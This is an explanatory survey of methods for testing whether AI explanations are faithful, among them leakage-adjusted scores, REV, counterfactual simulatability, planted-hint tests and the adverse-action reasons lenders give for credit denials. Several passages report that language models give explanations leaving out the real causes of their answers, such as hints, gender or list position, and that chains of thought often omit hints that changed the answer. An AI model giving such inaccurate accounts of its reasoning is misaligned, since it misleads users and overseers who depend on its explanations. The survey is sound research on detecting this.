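An explanation that consists of "The answer is B" gets a perfect score in forward simulation. A feature selector can only encode the answer in its choice of features, but a written explanation can state it. Excluding every explanation that gives away the answer would leave very few to study. Hase and colleagues estimate that human explanations do this about 85% of the time in one dataset and 97% in another, since a good reason often points to its conclusion.

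They count an explanation as leaking if the observer can predict the answer from the explanation without seeing the question. Their leakage-adjusted score (LAS) is the average of the gains for the two groups, with equal weight for each:

$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{gain}_{\text{leaking}} + \text{gain}_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

The adjustment made a large difference on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The observer predicted 92.3% of a model's answers when given explanations the model wrote after choosing each answer, and 90.1% of human answers when given human explanations. But the model's explanations had a LAS of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human ones.

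LAS limits the reward for leaking but does not remove it. If the observer would have predicted 70% of the answers anyway, "The answer is B" still raises accuracy by 30 points within the leaking group. And when 97% of explanations leak, half of the score depends on the other 3%. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) also warns that frequent leakage may make the averaging ineffective.

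Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, instead compare each explanation with a sentence that only combines the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?", this baseline is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One evaluator model predicts the answer $y$ from the baseline $b$ alone, and another also receives the explanation $r$:

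$$\text{REV} = \log g(y \mid r, b) - \log g'(y \mid b)$$

If the probability of the answer rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the score is $\ln 1.8$, or 0.59. An explanation that only repeats the answer should score about zero, because the baseline already contains the answer.

REV estimates only the information that a particular kind of model can extract from an explanation, which *RORA* (2024) describes as usable information under computational constraints. Ordinary mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, for whom an encrypted explanation is as informative as a plain one. Without REV's limit, the reader could usually recover the answer from the baseline alone, and then no explanation could score above zero.

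On another set of everyday questions, LAS gave high scores even to the baseline sentences, while REV gave them low ones. REV also ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters. However, it can't show whether an explanation gives the performer's actual reason, because its evaluators learn from correct answers and human explanations, and receive only the answer and explanation to be scored from the performer. When Chen, Brahman and colleagues applied REV to GPT-3, GPT-3's explanations for wrong answers scored about as well as those for right ones.

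### Predicting answers to changed questions

A third remedy is to have the observer predict the model's answers to other questions. If a model answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) define an explanation's precision as the share of these predictions that are correct. They leave out questions on which the explanation has no bearing, and separately measure how varied the remaining questions are, which they call generality.

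In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, because people in Muslim-majority Morocco do not commonly eat pork. A reader would infer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't. On yes/no questions of this kind, GPT-4's explanations had a precision of 83.9% when it wrote them after answering and 81.1% when it reasoned step by step first. Precision had almost no correlation (about 0.02) with how plausible people found the explanations.

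An explanation can no longer score well just by stating the original answer. But if most of the changed questions have the same answer as the original, a reader can still achieve high precision by repeating it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues did not measure how well readers would have predicted the new answers without the explanation.

### Current models explaining themselves

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, combine changed inputs with a baseline. They divide the gain by the largest gain that was possible:

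$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise prediction accuracy from 70% to 79%, the normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is 30%, because they correct 9 of the 30 errors in every hundred predictions.

Mayne and colleagues turned records from seven datasets, on topics including heart disease, income and moral dilemmas, into text. They had 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answer a question with two possible answers about each record and explain their choice. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted the answers to 7,000 changed inputs with and without the explanations. For most of the datasets, each changed input was another real record that differed from the original in at most two features.

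Explanations from all 18 models helped observers predict the models' answers, raising average accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. The average NSG was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. No explanation could have reached an NSG of 100%, because the models sometimes answer the same question differently. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have had an NSG of 77.8%, compared with 35.6% for its explanations.

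To test whether models have special knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Average NSG fell by 1.7 to 4.3 points, depending on the model family. The drop was consistent, and they interpret it as evidence of self-knowledge. But the substitutes still provided 88% to 95% of the original NSG, so most of the benefit came from information that another model could supply from the question and answer alone.

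People may also benefit less from explanations than models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to altered yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. When models made the predictions instead, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. The human sample was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but people who rely on such explanations risk becoming more confident without becoming much more accurate.

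The benefit also varies by task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to longer outputs. Explanations helped people predict news summaries but left much room for improvement on medical suggestions.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no benefit from written explanations in predicting a harder kind of behaviour. They searched tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, for unexpected responses, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" reduced this to 1 of 30.

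Observers had to judge whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was "yes" if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and "no" if it changed it by at most 15. Five observers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, predicted no better with explanations from Qwen3-8B or Qwen3.5-397B than without them. Karvonen and colleagues then trained both Qwen models on the results of such experiments. The new explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

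Sparse autoencoders did not help either. Karvonen and colleagues let Opus 4.8 look up which latents were active in the performer and read a written description of each, but it predicted no better than from the conversation alone. Two other tools for reading activations also failed to help.

These results are compatible with those of Mayne and colleagues. A patient record lists a few features, and an explanation only has to point to the ones that matter. Karvonen and colleagues selected behaviours because they were unexpected, which tends to exclude cases where the obvious reason is the right one.

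### Planted hints

Researchers can check an explanation more directly by putting a possible cause of the model's answer in the prompt. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)." If the model reliably switches to B, the hint caused the change and the explanation should mention it. This gives researchers ground truth about the model rather than the task, but only for one cause of its answer.

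Anthropic's 2025 study applied this test to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it.

Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement, but they may also leave it out of the final answer for brevity. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer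 usually won't learn about the hint.

The rates are approximate because they depend on how the responses are classified. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

They also leave out false alarms, so an explainer that attributed every answer to the hint would score 100%. Karvonen and colleagues therefore included cases in which the model would have given the same answer without the hint. The table shows their results for moral questions in which the user had stated an opinion.

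| Explainer of Qwen3.5-397B's answers | Blames the opinion when it changed the answer | Blames the opinion when it made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, before training | 0% | 0% |
| The model itself, after training on explanations | 61% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% |

Opus's explanations were no better than chance at distinguishing the cases where the opinion mattered from those where it didn't, even though Opus would get a perfect score on the usual measure, which covers only the middle column. Of the three models, only the trained one did better than chance.

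Mayne and colleagues object instead that the test will run out of cases as models learn to ignore hints. Planted hints may also differ from what influences models in ordinary use. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids hints and looks for contradictions on standard benchmarks. If a model answers "yes" to both "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", it cannot have followed sound reasoning both times.

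### Helpful on average, silent about the cause

The same explainer can score high on the prediction test and low on the hint test. Suppose a model answers 100 medical questions. It relies on the symptoms in 95 of them and follows an answer suggested by the user in the other five, but it always gives the symptoms as its reason. An observer then predicts its answer to a changed version of each question, and gets 70 right without the explanations. With them, the observer gets all 95 of the symptom-based answers right and is misled on the other five, so the NSG is 25/30, or 83%. A hint test would include only the five questions where the suggestion decided the answer, and the model would score zero.

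An explanation that passes the hint test doesn't necessarily help predict the model either. For example, "I followed your suggestion" may be true, but it doesn't indicate how the model will answer when nobody suggests anything.

Although Mayne and colleagues report positive results, they also found that 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It drove on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly. If the models had followed the stated principle, they would have driven on in both versions, so the explanation left out the influence of gender.

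The test revealed this omission only because the changed version swapped the genders. If every changed version had altered something else, the principle might have predicted the answers well. The choice of changed inputs therefore determines which omissions a prediction test can find.

Karvonen and colleagues give an example where the missing cause is less obvious. Qwen3-8B had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its chain of thought attributed the choice to the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses, although it was just as popular.

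## Choosing a test for the reasons given in credit denials

Regulation B and the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act require lenders in the United States to tell people why they were refused credit, so a lender needs a way to find the reasons and an auditor needs a way to check them. The lender's adverse action notice must either give specific reasons or, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, offer to supply them within 30 days if the applicant asks within 60.

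The regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), requires the lender to disclose the principal reasons for a denial. Under its official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender need not state how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the CFPB thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It doesn't prescribe a method for choosing them. One acceptable method is to find the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed, and another is to use the average for all applicants.

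In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use these notices to study how to choose between faithfulness tests that give conflicting results. They read the rules as requiring faithfulness to the model. On that reading, the lender with two matching columns could not give property tax as a reason, however well it predicts the decisions, because the model doesn't use it.

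### How a bank would fill in the notice

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure at the bank Wells Fargo, which later filed a patent application for it. They compare the declined applicant, $D$, with a reference profile that the model would approve, $A$. The quantity to explain is the difference in $f$, the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment). With two factors, the contribution of the first is

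$$E_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[f(x_1^D, x_2^D) - f(x_1^A, x_2^D)\big] + \big[f(x_1^D, x_2^A) - f(x_1^A, x_2^A)\big]\Big\}$$

This is the effect of changing the first factor from the reference value to the applicant's, averaged over the two possible values of the other factor. The method is called Baseline Shapley. With more factors, it averages over all orders in which they can be changed, as SHAP does, but it uses a single reference instead of an average over many records. The notice then lists the factors with the largest contributions.

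In a simulated example, a bank declines anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeds 25%. One applicant has a probability of 29.4%, compared with 1.6% for the reference profile. Nair and colleagues group closely related measures because changing only one of them could create an unrealistic applicant. With this grouping, the age of the applicant's credit history accounts for 59% of the difference and recent credit inquiries for 36%, so the notice would list those two.

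### Three tests with different favourites

Shanklin and colleagues compare three existing tests an auditor might apply to such an explanation. Let $s$ be the model's score in favour of the decision, $\phi$ an attribution, and $R$ a set of features selected as the rationale. The input $x^R$ keeps only the features in $R$, and $x^{\setminus R}$ keeps only the others.

$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [s(x) - s(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

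$$\text{sufficiency} = s(x) - s(x^R), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = s(x) - s(x^{\setminus R})$$

Infidelity subtracts a random change $I$ from the input and compares the fall in the score with the fall that the attribution predicts. Sufficiency measures how much the score falls when only the rationale is left, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when the rationale is removed. Low infidelity, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness are good.

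In their example, an input has four features and a score of 20. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. With only two features left, the score is 1 for features 1 and 2, 7 for features 2 and 3, 6 for features 3 and 4, and 5 for features 1 and 4. Each rationale consists of an attribution's two highest-ranked features.

| Attribution | Rationale | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
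|---|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The two tests rank the explanations differently. Sufficiency ranks the second row above the third because keeping only features 2 and 3 gives a score of 7, while keeping only features 3 and 4 gives 6. Comprehensiveness reverses the order because removing features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 5, while removing features 3 and 4 leaves 1. Every score is exact, so measurement error cannot be the cause of the disagreement.

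The reversal between sufficiency and comprehensiveness depends on interactions between features. If the score were a sum of separate contributions, the two measures would always add to the same total, so a rationale that did better on one would also do better on the other.

### The choices inside a test

Shanklin and colleagues write all such tests in one general form:

$$\text{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega; s)\big]$$

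For an explanation $e$, $\nu$ determines which altered inputs the test compares with the original, $\ell$ defines a favourable response from the model, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the results. Eight published tests have been rewritten this way without changing how any of them ranks explanations. The table describes four of them.

| Test | Comparisons | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
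| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The score changes as the attribution predicts | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls a lot | One comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | One comparison |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | The score falls more for sets with a larger total attribution | Correlation |

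The bank's procedure also fits this form. Shanklin and colleagues score a notice with a correlation:

$$\operatorname{corr}(\Delta_G,\ p_G)$$

Each comparison sets a group of factors $G$ to their reference values. $\Delta_G$ is the resulting fall in the log-odds, and $p_G$ is the share of the notice's factors that are in $G$. A notice scores well if the log-odds fall further when $G$ contains more of the listed factors. Shanklin and colleagues weight the groups so that this score ranks notices of equal length exactly as their average Baseline Shapley contribution does. The bank's own choice of reasons therefore always ranks first, so a top score is no evidence for that choice. The formula is useful because it shows which choices the bank would have to defend.

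A notice is not required to explain how a factor counted, so it lists factors without amounts. Infidelity scores the amounts and therefore tests information that the notice doesn't include.

### Which approved applicant to compare with

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the cut-off. The notice has to explain why the lender declined the application instead of approving it, and applicants need to learn where they fell short. The CFPB's example of people who only just passed also supports this choice.

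Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a much safer profile. The log-odds are −4.12 for the reference, −1.10 at the cut-off and −0.88 for the applicant, so only about 7% of the difference being explained lies between the applicant and the cut-off. The rules favour a reference near the cut-off but don't require one, since the CFPB's other example uses the average of all applicants.

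*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) simulated credit records and compared each declined applicant with 50 people just on the approved side of the cut-off, chosen either at random or for their similarity to the applicant. The leading reason for denial differed between the two methods for 32% of declined applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula for default risk, while keeping the same random comparison group, changed the leading reason for only about 7%.

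One applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit on revolving accounts such as credit cards. Compared with the random group, late payments contributed 1.87 to the difference in log-odds and revolving credit contributed −0.07. Everyone in the similar group also had late payments, but they used only 27% of their credit on average. Compared with that group, revolving credit contributed 1.14 and late payments 0.61. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large. Both sets of contributions correctly describe the model, so Sarpong and Commey want studies to report the reference along with the attribution.

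The same applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, yet the age of the credit file was the second-largest reason for denial, at 0.40, when the applicant was compared with the random group. The simulation is designed to make younger files less risky for people who use much of their credit. A notice listing "age of credit history" would be accurate, but this applicant would probably conclude that 24 years was too short. Nair and colleagues want lenders to use models in which a longer credit history can never raise the predicted risk, which would avoid this problem.

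### Sharing out a joint effect

The legal setting gives less guidance on interactions. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant with a short credit history and high credit use. Together these add 4 to the log-odds, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. The table also shows the other two tests for this example.

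| Factors in the notice | Average Baseline Shapley contribution | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Credit history, late payments | 2.5 | 6.5 | 7 |

The bank's ranking agrees with sufficiency here, but comprehensiveness fits the aim of telling applicants what to fix. Correcting either credit history or credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

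Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone also fails in some cases. If a penalty applies whenever either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would be ranked as having any effect. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave the question open. They conclude that a lender who uses the Shapley ranking must explain why the reasons given to the applicant should depend on how joint effects are divided.

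The lender in this example could list all four factors. The order matters when there are more reasons than a useful notice can hold. Other disclosures could also help people find errors. A Colorado law that takes effect on January 1 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan and to let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

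### An incomplete requirement or poor measurements?

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that hasn't been fully specified. An explanation has to make a correct claim about the model's behaviour, but a list of features doesn't determine which claim is being made. It could mean that the decision depended on those features or that they were enough to produce it. The exact reversal between sufficiency and comprehensiveness is good evidence for this view, since both results are true of the same model.

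The evidence that all the tests share one requirement is weaker. The general form admits only tests based on the model's outputs for the original and altered inputs. It excludes the view that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal computation, which Shanklin and colleagues mention as a possible rival. The eight tests agree on a standard of accuracy partly because of how the researchers selected them. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to attributions and rationales.

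On a rival view, the target is fixed and some metrics measure it badly. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, 2019) treat the true relevance of each pixel as that target. They cannot observe it, so they check reliability instead, because a metric that gives inconsistent results cannot be valid. They applied several metrics to heat maps for one image classifier, produced by four explainers and by an edge detector that does not use the classifier.

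They measured how consistently each metric ranked the explainers from one image to the next, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency. The highest value was 0.48, and researchers often consider anything below 0.65 unreliable. Different metrics also agreed poorly with each other. Two of the metrics from the decision-tree tests, faithfulness estimate and region perturbation, were compared across images in pixel-by-pixel versions, and their correlation ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for a gradient method.

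Some of this inconsistency clearly comes from how the explainers were measured. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the average colour, the top-ranked explainer changed from a gradient method to SHAP. The replacement colour has nothing to do with which pixels mattered to the model, which is what a heat map is meant to show. The edge detector also ranked among the best when they replaced the least important pixels first, probably because repainting flat areas removes little information.

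Other disagreements fit Shanklin and colleagues' account better. Replacing the most important pixels tests whether the output depends on them, while replacing the least important ones tests whether the output stays the same without them. A ranking of explainers that varies between images isn't necessarily unreliable either, because one explainer may really be better on some images and worse on others. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one model and one dataset, and they acknowledge that they couldn't separate the causes. The imperfect scores of correct explanations in the decision-tree tests are similarly ambiguous.

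With more reliable measures, an auditor would still have to decide which claim to test. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024), which uses similar checks, treats reliability as necessary for validity but no guarantee of it. The auditor could measure sufficiency perfectly and still have chosen the wrong test for a notice meant to show applicants what to correct.

### Distillation fidelity and answer keys

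Shanklin and colleagues' framework does not directly cover distillation fidelity or comparison with a ground-truth explanation, but part of their reasoning applies to both. Infidelity treats an attribution as a small linear surrogate and measures its squared error on altered copies of one input. Like infidelity, distillation fidelity depends on which inputs the researcher compares and how they combine the errors. For credit notices, even a perfect match with the model's predictions would not be enough, because the reasons must be factors that the lender's model scored. Surrogates that hide race can match nearly every decision and still break that rule.

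A ground-truth explanation fixes some of the same choices in advance, but even one calculated from the model's formula depends on a reference group. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, where the true formula is known, the exact contribution of file age for the applicant with the 24-year-old account is 0.46 compared with the random group and 0.005 compared with the similar group.
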